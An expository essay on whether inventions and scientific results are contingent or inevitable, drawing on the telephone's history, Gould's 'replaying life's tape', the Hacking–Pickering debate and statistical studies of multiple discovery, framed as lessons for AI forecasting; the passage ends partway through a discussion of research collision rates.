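# Contingency and inevitability in the history of technology, and their lessons for AI forecasting

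## What does it mean to call a discovery contingent or inevitable?

Historians, philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether discoveries and inventions had to happen when and how they did. Some hold that technology advances along a more or less fixed route, and that if the people credited with each step had not taken it, others would have. Others think the route depends on accidents, such as who met whom or which design sold first, and that different accidents would have led to different machines and perhaps a different science. The dispute matters outside history because people who forecast new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), often reason from the history of earlier technologies.

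An outcome is *contingent* if it would have been different, or would not have happened, had some earlier event gone another way that was possible at the time. It is *inevitable* under stated conditions if nearly every course of events possible from a given starting point would have led to it. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from not stating the outcome, the starting point and the conditions.

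### The telephone without Bell

On 14 February 1876, the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech over a wire. One was a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf and amateur inventor. The other was from Elisha Gray, a professional electrical inventor, who filed a caveat, a formal notice that he meant to develop and patent an idea later. Both documents described changing the strength of a current by moving a wire in a liquid. According to *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981), Bell's papers arrived some hours before Gray's, though the order is still disputed.

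Bell may have mattered more to the telephone than the technology writer Kevin Kelly suggests. Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, argues that telephone wires would have crossed the country whichever man had won the patent, but the details in Hounshell make this less certain. Gray realised in January 1875 that some simple device could transmit the voice, but set the idea aside to work on a multiplex telegraph, which would carry many messages over one wire and looked far more profitable. That October he wrote that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". After the two filings, Gray's attorney explained that a prompt full application could still force a contest over priority, but advised against one. Gray's financial backer also wanted to stick to multiplex telegraphy, and Gray dropped the matter. Even after watching Bell demonstrate a telephone in June 1876,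 Gray expected its commercial value to be limited.

The idea of the telephone also predated Bell. Johann Reis, a German schoolmaster, had built a device for reproducing music and the voice in 1861 and coined the word "telephone" for it. The leading telegraph journal dismissed it as a curiosity. The idea would easily have survived without Bell, but the people best placed to turn it into a business did not want it.

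So what exactly would have differed? The word "inevitable" runs together at least five questions:

- **Whether** a telephone would have appeared at all. Very probably yes, since several people had come close.
- **When** it would have appeared. Perhaps years later, because an invention without a champion can sit unused, as Reis's did.
- **In what order** it would have come relative to other inventions. Gray and Bell's own backer, Gardiner Hubbard, both put the multiplex telegraph first.
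- **In what form** it would have reached customers. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, were improved versions of a magnet-and-diaphragm instrument that Bell had tried in 1875, and did not use the liquid transmitter at all. Gray might have sold something else.
- **By whose hand** it would have come. Here the answer plainly changes.

A person can think one of these is inevitable without thinking the rest are. After surveying research on innovation, for example, Clancy (2022) argues in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that a different history could greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major technological paradigms would tend to emerge eventually.

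### Replaying the tape

The best-known way to think about such questions comes from biology. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment called "replaying life's tape". We rewind to some moment in the past, erase everything that happened afterwards, let events run again, and see whether the result resembles the original. Gould had in mind the animals of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed from the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Only a few of its many body plans left descendants. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. If survival was largely a matter of chance, *Pikaia* could easily have died out in a second run, and humans might then never have evolved.

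In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher John Beatty (2006) separates two claims that Gould was making at once. Contingency as *unpredictability* means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Contingency as *causal dependence* means that different starting points lead to different outcomes, so the result carries a trace of its past. Whales, for example, are legless like fish, but they still have rudimentary pelvises from four-legged ancestors. A marble at the bottom of a bowl carries no such trace, because it could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim. Beatty also offers a combined definition, under which a sequence of events is contingent when its earlier states were necessary but not sufficient for the outcome.

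Contingency in the sense of causal dependence doesn't require chance. A deterministic process may be so sensitive to its starting conditions that a tiny change in them alters everything later. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem uses this sensitivity to define contingency as a matter of degree. An outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions.

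Beatty's later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, argues against reading Gould's replay as one with an altered starting point, because altering the start by hand skips the question of whether the change could have happened. Supposing that Bell had stayed in Britain is an alteration of this kind. It is harder, but usually more useful, to start again from 1870 exactly as it was and ask how often Bell ends up in Boston among people who knew the latest work on sound.

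An outcome can be unpredictable even if nature is deterministic. Martin (2013), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, applies Beatty's distinction to science and describes a weaker version, "incompleteness contingency", in which an outcome is unpredictable relative to a particular set of causes, though other causes may explain it fully. For example, an observer in 1875 who knew everything about telegraph engineering and the telegraph market would have had good reason to expect a multiplex telegraph, but not the telephone, because those causes didn't include Alexander Graham Bell, an amateur in telegraphy who taught speech for a living.

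### Inevitable at what level, from when, and given what?

Whether an outcome counts as contingent or inevitable depends on how broadly one states it, which is its *level of description*. Beatty recounts the example of anole lizards on four Caribbean islands. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet each island has its own short-legged lizard suited to twigs and its own longer-legged lizard suited to trunks and the ground. Evolution repeated these types on each island, with different species each time.

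The same is true of electric light. Kelly grants that a bulb with a coil of carbonized bamboo was not inevitable, but holds that "the electric incandescent light bulb" was, and cites a list of 23 people who made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. The list is good evidence that somebody would make a thin conductor glow by passing a current through it. It is weaker evidence that somebody would make a usable lamp, because many of the early bulbs burned out quickly or needed costly platinum. The Roots of Progress essay *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"* argues that an impractical version is only a prototype, and that Edison's laboratory therefore did invent the light bulb. If only practical bulbs count, far fewer than 23 people were independent inventors.

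Kelly also borrows the inventor Danny Hillis's comparison of invention to a funnel. Perhaps ten thousand people think of an invention, a tenth of them see how it might be done, a tenth of those work out the details, a tenth of those get a design to run for long, and one makes it stick. Kelly concludes that somebody was 100% likely to succeed with the light bulb, and that Edison's own chance was one in 10,000. But if ten thousand people each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance, at least one of them succeeds only about 63% of the time. With thirty thousand people, the figure is 95%. Neither number describes the light bulb, because Hillis offered a metaphor and real inventors copy one another. But the calculation shows that calling an invention inevitable requires many serious attempts relative to the odds against each.

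Describing an outcome broadly makes it easier to argue that it was inevitable, but the consequences people care about often depend on the details. Kelly gives an example from the historian Spencer Weart. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently derived the four-factor formula, which is used to calculate when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. The teams wrote the formula differently and attached different importance to it. Only two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to make the bomb.

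How inevitable an invention looks depends as much on the starting date as on the wording of the claim. If history were replayed from 1878, with dynamos and good vacuum pumps available and several inventors already at work, a saleable electric lamp by 1900 would look close to certain. In a replay from 1750, half a century before Alessandro Volta's battery gave experimenters a steady current, the same lamp would depend on a series of *prerequisites*, meaning knowledge, materials or tools without which nobody could have made it work. If there were five prerequisites, each with an independent 90% chance of arriving in time, all five would arrive in time in only 59% of replays.

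*Inevitability in History* (1971) analyses inevitability as a relation between two events, in which the earlier one ensures that the later one happens, rather than as a property of a single event. A claim that a discovery was inevitable should therefore say which earlier conditions it assumes. Electric light, for example, needed customers who would pay for it and investors who could wait, as well as pumps and dynamos. Few inevitabilists would deny that discoveries depend on such conditions. Kinzel points out in *State of the field* that even the physicist Steven Weinberg, who expects physics to arrive at one final theory wherever it starts, accepts that a collapse of funding could end research in particle physics.

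Adding conditions to a claim of inevitability makes it safer, but with enough conditions the claim becomes empty. Martin takes this warning from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who named the two camps in the debate over whether an equally successful science could have had different content. If an inevitabilist requires scientists in an alternative history to ask the same questions with the same instruments and assumptions, the claim is only that identical investigations give identical results. Edison's bamboo filament also becomes inevitable if we hold fixed his laboratory, its budget and its search through plant fibres.

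The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. "Electric light was inevitable given cheap current" and "electric light was contingent on cheap current" can both be true of the same history, and Kinzel shows that many disputes about science are of this kind. The camps can still disagree about which conditions mattered and how easily those conditions could have failed. For the telephone, the condition that stands out is Western Union's success with multiplex telegraphy. In 1872 Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, adopted a system that sent two messages at once over a wire, and its success drew both Bell and Gray into the field. Bell also worked faster after hearing of Gray's experiments in 1874. They reached the Patent Office on the same day in good part because they were seeking the same prize and watching each other, so the coincidence is weaker evidence of inevitability than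 it would be if neither had known of the other's work.

### Certain but undatable, contingent but foreseeable

An invention can be inevitable even if it is impossible to predict when it will arrive. Suppose that once an invention becomes possible, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody makes it work. It will almost certainly arrive, and the average wait is 20 years. But there is about a 10% chance that it arrives within two years, and about a 10% chance that it still hasn't arrived after 45.

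The Roots of Progress describes invention as a random process in which stronger economic motives and more people able to try shorten the expected gap between an enabling scientific discovery and the invention. Even so, a delay of two or three decades would not be surprising. It argues that a practical computer could not have existed before the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907. ENIAC, by its account the first fully electronic computer, was completed in 1945. Someone in 1907 who was sure that electronic computers would be built would still have had almost no idea when.

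A contingent outcome can also become foreseeable once its causes are in place. The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues grew twelve cloned populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical conditions that included citrate, a compound the bacteria could not use as food. According to Beatty, no population had evolved the ability to use it after 30,000 generations, but by 31,500 one had. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw that population's ancestors and run its evolution again. The ability evolved repeatedly. Nobody could have predicted on the first day which population would evolve it, but someone who knew what had already changed in that lineage could reasonably have bet on it over the other eleven. Likewise, nobody in 1870 had reason to expect a telephone from Bell, but by the summer of 1876 he had a patent, a working instrument and the determination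 to continue, so a commercial telephone was a reasonable bet.

### What a forecaster can take from a past case

A past case supports a forecast only if its outcome was typical of what could have happened. For example, someone might argue that telegraph experts wrongly dismissed the telephone, so experts who dismiss a new technology today are probably wrong too. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the telephone's early success was, which we can't learn from the outcome alone. If history were rerun from 1875 and nearly every run produced a telephone industry within a few years, then the experts misjudged the situation and the case is some evidence for the argument. If the telephone remained a curiosity for another twenty years in most runs, then their judgment was sound for the period they cared about, and Bell's success was unlikely.

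*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable or more likely than it seemed beforehand, makes the problem worse. Pievani argues in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* that this bias is behind much of the talk of discoveries that were "in the air", because people look back at the coincidences that led to a result and treat them as destiny.

Forecasters often collect many cases to avoid relying on one. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question, and a *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. This helps, but each case still happened only once. If ten outcomes were each decided by a coin toss, seven or more would go the same way about one time in three, and a base rate of 70% would then be due to chance. The choice of cases can also mislead. People call inventions inevitable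 only after they arrive, so a reference class of famous "inevitable" inventions leaves out the ones that never did.

The prediction also has to be no more specific than the outcome that was robust in the past case. If some kind of telephone was bound to come, that is a reason to expect some kind of advanced AI, but not a particular design, company or year, and only if the two cases are alike in the conditions that mattered.

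## Could a different science have been equally successful?

Some philosophers and historians think that a science as good as ours could have had different contents, perhaps without genes or quarks. Yet the case for inevitability ought to be strongest in science. Bell and Gray could have sold different instruments, but any competent physicist who measures the speed of light today should get the same answer, because nobody chose it.

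### Hacking's question

Ian Hacking named the two camps in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), he posed the question precisely: if the results of a scientific investigation are correct, would any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject matter "at least implicitly contain or imply the same results"? Inevitabilists answer yes, while contingentists answer no and hold that science could have developed differently and been as successful as ours without being equivalent to it.

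This wording excludes possibilities that nobody disputes, such as that people might never have taken up science. Trizio adds in *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* that there is little point in comparing what we know about planets with what someone else might have learned about plants.

The word "implicitly" matters because a science can lack a result without contradicting it. In 1953 the biologist Peter Medawar asked why a pregnant woman's immune system does not reject the fetus, half of whose genes are foreign to her. In 1998 a team in Augusta, Georgia, offered an answer. They found that an enzyme in the placenta, IDO, breaks down an amino acid that the attacking immune cells need. Hacking can easily imagine immunologists who never looked at IDO and still came to understand the immune system better than we do. An inevitabilist can reply that the finding, if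 true, follows in principle from what those immunologists know, even if none of them works it out. So the contingentist has to describe a science that lacks our results even by implication.

Equal success is harder to define, because scientists partly set their own standards. Hacking borrows one standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a series of theories progressive if the later ones keep the confirmed predictions of the earlier ones and add new predictions. Another standard is practical achievements, such as vaccines and the grain yields of Kansas. But if a rival science had to produce all our vaccines and fertilisers to count as equally successful, it would need most of our scientific results, and inevitabilism would be true by definition. Hacking therefore asks only for comparable successes. A rival medicine might be unable to prevent some kind of miscarriage that ours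 can, but be able to treat Down syndrome in the womb.

Hacking's own answer depends on whether the rival scientists have to ask the same questions as ours. Hacking calls a question *live* when it makes sense to people at the time and they have some way to find or test an answer. Once a question is live, the natural world determines the answer, regardless of society. But history determines which questions become live. Hacking suggests, for example, that military funding after the Second World War shaped which questions made sense to researchers. Hacking therefore expects two sciences that ask the same questions to reach the same answers. Sciences that ask different questions could be equally successful with different results, though the results would not contradict each other.

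Trizio would not count this as full contingentism, because results that don't conflict can be added together. According to Kinzel, the philosopher Léna Soler also requires a rival science that nobody could reconcile with ours, such as one that describes a world made of different things.

### Physics without quarks

Hacking's main example of a contingentist is the sociologist Andrew Pickering, whose *Constructing Quarks* (1984) is a history of particle physics. Quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the basic constituents of matter. Pickering claimed that physicists did not have to arrive at the idea of the quark, and that their science could have flourished without it. He did not claim that physicists manufactured quarks.

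When an experiment doesn't give the result physicists expected, they can change the theory, rebuild the detector, revise their account of how it works, or analyse the data differently. They keep adjusting until all of these are consistent with one another, which Pickering calls a robust fit. Because they can adjust so many things, the argument goes, physicists studying the same subject might reach more than one robust fit.

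Pickering then applies this to the 1970s, when particle physicists changed their instruments along with their theories. For years they had recorded particle tracks in bubble chambers, which they now partly replaced with new kinds of detector. Pickering thinks the older physics was still workable, and that physicists "never seem to have been obliged to make the decisions they did". If so, the agreement between quark theory and experiment is weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks, because physicists had adjusted each to suit the other.

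But showing that physicists had a choice does not show that the other choice would have been as successful. Nobody has developed the older physics for another fifty years, so nobody knows whether it would have run into problems. The philosopher Steven French, whose view Kinzel reports, doubts that a roughly sketched alternative counts as a genuine historical possibility.

The standard of success is also generous. *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* (Aylward, 2019) quotes Hacking's statement of the contingentist position, in which the alternative physics only has to succeed by standards that would have developed along with it. Almost any research tradition that survives could pass that test.

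Other critics deny that the choices were open. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin has studied past scientific controversies and argued that in each case the evidence made only one decision rational. The sociologist Harry Collins, one of Franklin's opponents, had studied early reports of surprisingly strong gravitational waves. Collins thought that scientists were reasonable to reject the reports, but that accepting them would also have been reasonable.

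Kinzel separates disputes like this one, about what scientists accept in the short term, from disputes about where science ends up. Collins could be right about the short term without doing much to undermine inevitabilism. Even if scientists had accepted the early reports of gravitational waves, they would probably have had to give them up after 2015, when far more sensitive detectors picked up waves much weaker than those reports had described.

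### A rival with the same predictions

The physicist and philosopher James Cushing could point to a fully developed rival theory, which Pickering could not. Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale, gives the probabilities of measurement results. In the standard, or Copenhagen, interpretation, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a version with the same predictions in which every particle always has a definite position and moves deterministically. Its drawback is *non-locality*, meaning that the motion of one particle can depend instantly on others far away, but the standard theory is non-local too.

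In *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994), Cushing argued that Bohm's theory lost to the Copenhagen interpretation largely because it came late. As Trizio explains the argument, physicists could not use experiments to decide between the two theories, because both make the same predictions. Physicists in the 1920s could have formulated Bohm's theory. The few further results they needed were also within reach, such as a proof that the sudden "collapse" of a quantum state during measurement does not allow faster-than-light signals. Given a choice between a nearly classical picture of the world and a radical break with classical physics, they would have found the nearly classical one attractive. By the time Bohm published his theory in 1952, physicists had grown used to the radical picture, and his seemed odd.

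This is good evidence that the order in which ideas arrive can affect which theory scientists believe. Whether it is evidence of a different *science* depends on what counts as the result. Martin points out that Bohm's and the Copenhagen versions can be seen as two interpretations of a single theory, since Cushing's story changes nothing in its empirical content. An inevitabilist could accept all of Cushing's history and still say that the equations and predictions came out the same. Cairns (2021), in *Contingent and Inevitable Elements of Quantum Mechanics*, argues similarly, and finds surprisingly much contingency in the subject that is still consistent with inevitabilist claims.

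A contingentist can fairly reply that whether the world is deterministic is important. But the predictions matter more to a forecaster, because an engineer who relied only on the predictions of quantum mechanics would have designed the same device if physicists had adopted Bohm's interpretation.

### What would alien physicists find?

Steven Weinberg defended inevitability by imagining aliens. In 1996 Weinberg wrote that if we ever met intelligent creatures from a distant planet and translated their scientific works, we would find that they had discovered the same laws as we had. This was a claim about fundamental physics only, as alien biology could be quite different. The argument runs roughly as follows:

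1. The fundamental laws of physics are the same everywhere, whoever studies them.
2. Physicists who keep testing their theories will eventually abandon those that conflict with the laws, or merge them into better ones, wherever they started.
3. Aliens whose physics was as successful as ours would have been doing this for long enough.
4. So their laws and ours would turn out to be the same.

Most of Weinberg's critics can accept that the laws are the same everywhere, but they doubt that different starting points stop mattering. Pickering, whom Aylward quotes, finds nothing in the practice of science to suggest that they do. Aylward adds that Weinberg's expectation of a single final theory is an unjustified extrapolation into the future. The aliens illustrate Weinberg's view but are not evidence for it, since nobody has met any.

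Hacking instead worries about what "the same laws" means. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can translate a language only by assuming that its speakers share many of our beliefs. If so, we would accept a translation of the aliens' physics only if it resembled ours, so the agreement would come from our method of translation.

Weinberg also offered a test that does not need translation: any adequate physics should allow someone to derive Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism. Hacking replies that derivation is often creative work. Around 1800 Laplace and Lagrange drew new consequences from Newton's laws, but they had to invent the mathematics first. Alien physicists might have to do something as original as Maxwell's own work to derive his equations from their theory.

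*Scientific realism* is the view that successful scientific theories are at least approximately true of a world that exists independently of us. The philosopher Howard Sankey's *Scientific Realism and the Inevitability of Science* (2007) concludes that realism alone has no evident implications for inevitability, since a theory can be true without anybody having thought of it. Realism does have such implications when combined with *reliabilism* about scientific method, the view that the methods of science tend to lead to the truth. If there is one world, and these methods reliably uncover truths about it, then separate groups who apply them to the same questions for long enough will tend to agree.

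Sankey still leaves plenty to chance along the way. Geologists took continental drift seriously only in the 1950s and 1960s, when the US Navy was funding ocean-floor research to support its submarines. Without that money they might have accepted it much later, but Sankey can still say that they would have accepted it eventually, because the conclusion is about a tendency and gives no date.

The strength of the tendency depends on how reliable the methods are, and the historical record on that is mixed. Aylward cites two philosophers against realist arguments of this kind. Larry Laudan pointed to once-successful theories that referred to things we no longer believe exist. Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that would have fitted their evidence just as well. Both points suggest that current agreement is weak evidence that the sciences have already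 converged, though neither shows that they won't eventually.

### "Put up or shut up"

Many physicists answer contingentists with a challenge that Hacking summarised as "put up or shut up". If physics could have succeeded without quarks, they say, show us that physics. Soler (2015), in a chapter of *Science as It Could Have Been*, breaks the challenge into steps, which Aylward reproduces:

1. The only convincing way to make contingentism plausible is to produce an actual alternative science. It must be genuine science, address similar questions and be of equal value.
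2. Nobody has produced one.
3. So contingentism is not plausible for now.
4. Inevitabilism is the default position, and only a plausible contingentism could threaten it.
5. So inevitabilism stands for now.

Soler answers that scientists rarely develop several theories of the same thing at once. They pick one and move people and money to it, so we should expect few mature rivals today whether or not rivals were possible. Soler also thinks the test is unfair, because an inevitabilist can always say that a candidate fails one of the three conditions or matches our science only for now. Soler regards Bohm's quantum mechanics as a convincing candidate.

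Contingentists also face a practical obstacle to producing an alternative science, because building one takes a lot of money, a long time and a whole community of researchers. Kidd (2015) argues in *Inevitability, contingency, and epistemic humility* that they could not meet the demand for an alternative even if many were possible, so their failure to meet it shows very little.

Kinzel points out that refusing the demand creates a problem for contingentists. If they say that a rival science would have needed different institutions, different funding and generations of different work, they are describing a world so unlike ours that we can hardly use evidence from our own history to work out what would have happened in it.

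Inevitabilists have the opposite problem. In the seventeenth century the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer used the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io to estimate the speed of light, and got about 140,000 miles per second, compared with the true figure of about 186,000. To say that Rømer would have found the right value with our instruments and no mistakes is the kind of empty claim Hacking warned against. Inevitabilists can instead point out that Rømer was only about a quarter too low, and that later scientists closed the gap using quite different methods. This is evidence of convergence on a single number, but it doesn't show that physicists had to describe matter in terms of quarks.

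Soler also imagined two communities of physicists who work in isolation for a long time and then meet. If they could not reconcile their theories, an inevitabilist could say that they needed more time. If they did reconcile them, a contingentist could say that they had changed both theories in the process. Kinzel concludes that no amount of evidence would force either side to give in. Kinzel seems right that evidence could not prove either side wrong, but too pessimistic about whether it could favor one of them. Each excuse becomes less believable the more often someone has to use it, and centuries of failed reconciliation ought to make an inevitabilist less confident.

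Kidd thinks that inevitabilists lack *epistemic humility*, a realistic sense of what people can know. To show that a result was inevitable, they would have to show that the questions, concepts, methods and institutions behind it were inevitable too, and nobody knows enough to do that. If they take those conditions as given, Kidd says, they have become contingentists. Kidd grants that a claim may be true even if nobody could establish it, but concludes that we should all be contingentists of some kind and ask only how far to take that view.

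It's not clear that humility supports the claim that a different science could have been equally successful. If we know too little about the possible histories of science to show that a result was inevitable, we also know too little to show that an equally successful rival was possible. Kidd relies on the many accidents that historians have found in the growth of scientific institutions and methods. Those accidents show that science could have developed differently, but not that it would have reached different results.

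Aylward thinks neither inevitabilism nor contingentism should be the default. The challenge to put up or shut up works only if inevitabilism is the default, and Aylward finds no good argument that it is. A contingentist could just as well demand an example of a result that could not have been otherwise. Aylward also thinks it a mistake to look for a single verdict on all of science, because the sciences differ so much in their methods and subjects. A convincing rival to standard quantum mechanics would be little evidence about whether immunology could have been different. The verdict can even change over time, since a contingent result may become inevitable once nothing remains that could plausibly divert scientists from it.

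So Aylward wants historians and philosophers to judge case by case. They can write careful histories of what might have happened, as Gregory Radick has done for a biology less centred on genes, an idea he later turned into a university course. They can look for results that separate groups reached independently. Or they can try to develop an alternative, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recommends. Success would show that the accepted theory was avoidable, but failure would show only that it was hard to avoid with the effort they put in.

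### Contingent in what respect, and on what?

Hacking invited readers to rate themselves from one, for a strong inevitabilist, to five, for a strong contingentist. He and Franklin both chose two. Martin argues that such a scale hides what people disagree about. Their positions differ in kind, not just in degree: Hacking thinks that scientists could have asked different questions, Sankey that they could have gathered different evidence, and Cushing that they could have chosen differently between theories with the same predictions.

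Instead of using the scale, Martin would ask which part of science could have been different and what that part depended on. The part might be the daily lives of scientists, their institutions, their methods, their interpretations of data or their theories. Early geneticists, for example, did much of their work on fruit flies, and the historian Robert Kohler has argued that this choice shaped the field. That makes a method contingent, but biologists working on another animal might still have reached conclusions compatible with ours. The historian Paul Forman made a bolder claim, that the content of a theory depended on society. He argued that physicists in 1920s Germany accepted chance as basic to quantum mechanics because of the unstable culture around them.

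Kinzel would also ask how good the alternative is supposed to be and how it differs from the science we have. Equal success is central for Hacking, but not every claim of contingency requires it. The historian Peter Bowler argues that if Darwin had never written *On the Origin of Species*, late nineteenth-century biologists would have favoured theories in which evolution moves towards a goal. Bowler does not claim that their biology would have been as good as ours. For someone trying to predict the next few decades of a field, Bowler's sort of contingency may matter more than Hacking's, because an inferior theory can last for decades.

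### From science to technology

Kinzel notes that Hacking does not count technological applications among the results of science, but parts of the argument still apply to machines. If an alternative to the telephone has to do everything the telephone did, for the same customers at the same price, then it is a telephone, and we are back to a tautology. A fairer test is whether something else could have met a comparable need about as well. Soler's point about missing rivals also applies, because companies stop developing designs that lose. The lack of a good rival today is therefore weak evidence that none was possible.

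Weinberg and Sankey have a reason to expect scientists to converge, because two theories that contradict each other can't both be true. That reason doesn't apply to technology, since very different machines can do the same job. Around 1900, for example, Americans could buy cars that ran on steam, electricity or petrol. Whether physics allows several equally successful theories of the same thing is a harder question.

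Nature still limits which designs work. A filament that burned out in minutes could not make a good lamp, however much demand there was. Among designs that work, success depends partly on buyers, prices and regulators, and what buyers want can change once a product exists. The experts who preferred the multiplex telegraph to the telephone were judging by what customers already paid for.

Someone could therefore agree with Weinberg about physics and still know little about which technologies to expect. Aliens who had discovered Maxwell's equations would have the physics to build a radio, but whether they built one would depend on whether they had reason to communicate at a distance and what other means they had of doing so.

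## Do inventions arrive once they become possible, whoever makes them?

People have often made the same discovery or invention independently. Sociologists call these cases *multiples*, and they call a discovery or invention made by only one person or group a *singleton*. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 multiples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had a list of 264.

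Merton wrote that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in Whitty, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). On this view, most discoveries made by one person would have been made by others too if that person hadn't published first. Merton argued that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments for this view.

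Merton thought that other people would eventually have rediscovered whatever a genius found, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them, so he did not conclude that great scientists were dispensable. If he was right, the early death of a scientist like Newton changes when many discoveries are made and who is credited with them, but not which ones are eventually made.

The theory is hard to test, though. An invention made independently by several people supports it, but so does an invention made by only one, if we assume that others would have made it later. To test the theory, we need to know how often nobody else was close. Merton (1963) conceded much of this in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that the inevitability of discoveries "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who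 solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed.

### A list without a denominator

We can't infer how common multiples are from a list of them. Merton's 264 would be nearly all of science if it consisted of 300 discoveries, but less than a tenth of one percent if it consisted of 300,000. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, makes this objection to all such lists. They prove that several people can have the same idea, but nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas.

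The entries also support different conclusions. Ogburn and Thomas counted Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity as a multiple because three botanists reached some of the same results in 1900. This is good evidence that somebody would have found the results eventually, but the 35-year gap makes it poor evidence that somebody would have found them soon.

Some entries may group different achievements under one broad description, as with the light bulb. Ogburn and Thomas credited the conservation of energy to five people in the 1840s. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, thought that these people had not all discovered the same thing. They had produced experimental and conceptual pieces, in a "rapid and often disorderly" way, that were soon combined into the theory.

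### What chance alone would produce

Multiples may not need a special explanation. Suppose that many people try to make a discovery, each with a small chance of success, and that none of them affects the others. If *m* of them succeed on average, the chance that exactly *k* succeed is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, which is the *Poisson distribution*. When *m* is 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds, a 37% chance that one person does, an 18% chance that two do and an 8% chance that three or more do. About 42% of the discoveries people made would then be multiples, even though more than a third of the possible discoveries never happened.

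A historian can estimate *m* from a list that contains only multiples. In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triples to doubles is *m*/3, so a list with one triple for every three doubles suggests that *m* is 1. The formula then gives the numbers of singletons and complete failures, which the list omits.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton applied the Poisson model in 1978 to the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, according to his *Select Publication Abstracts*. The model predicted almost all of the variation in how many discoveries had two independent contributors, how many had three, and so on. Simonton inferred that the lists omit a great many multiples, particularly those with few contributors, and that possible discoveries fail to happen so often that progress is largely indeterminate. In a 1979 paper, he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance,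 the spirit of the age, and genius as explanations. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age.

If Simonton is right, the same process produces singletons, multiples and failures, so singletons need no special explanation. A few multiples also would not be enough to show that a field's discoveries were inevitable. For a discovery to be 95% certain under this model, *m* has to be about 3, and then roughly 84% of the discoveries people made would be multiples.

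But nobody has observed the failures. Their number is extrapolated from the formula, which is right only if its assumptions hold. One assumption is clearly false because, as Merton stressed, hearing of a success stops other people from trying. Multiples are therefore rarer than we would expect from the number of capable people.

The model also assumes that every discovery has the same *m*, and newer data count against this. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's later collection of 1,434. In all four, discoveries with many independent contributors were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts, as we'd expect if some discoveries attract far more people than others.

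Unequal chances of discovery make inevitability less likely overall. If half of all possible discoveries had an *m* of 3 and the other half an *m* of 0.2, the average would be 1.6 and people would miss 43% of them, compared with only 20% if every discovery had an *m* of 1.6.

Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. To find multiples among modern papers, they used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. They took a high score as a sign that a paper had displaced its most-cited reference, and they counted papers that displaced the same reference as multiples. In one case, papers by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof. In another, James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA and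 one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's paper, which had wrongly proposed a triple helix.

The DNA case shows the weakness of the method, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. Two papers can displace the same reference without being independent, or without making the same discovery. The index can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that when one co-discoverer cites another, the index treats later papers that cite both as relying on older work. A single missing citation can move a paper's score from one end of the scale to the other. Like any list of famous inventions, a sample of highly cited breakthroughs also leaves out those that were possible but never made.

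### How often do researchers collide?

To get a rate, researchers have to start with all the work in some field and then look for duplicates. Clancy collects several attempts.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. This is consistent with the career figure, since a scientist who takes on 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk, has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

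The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data than a survey could provide. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally have to submit each structure to the Protein Data Bank to publish it, and the submission usually stays confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished work on the same or a closely related protein before either had announced it. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

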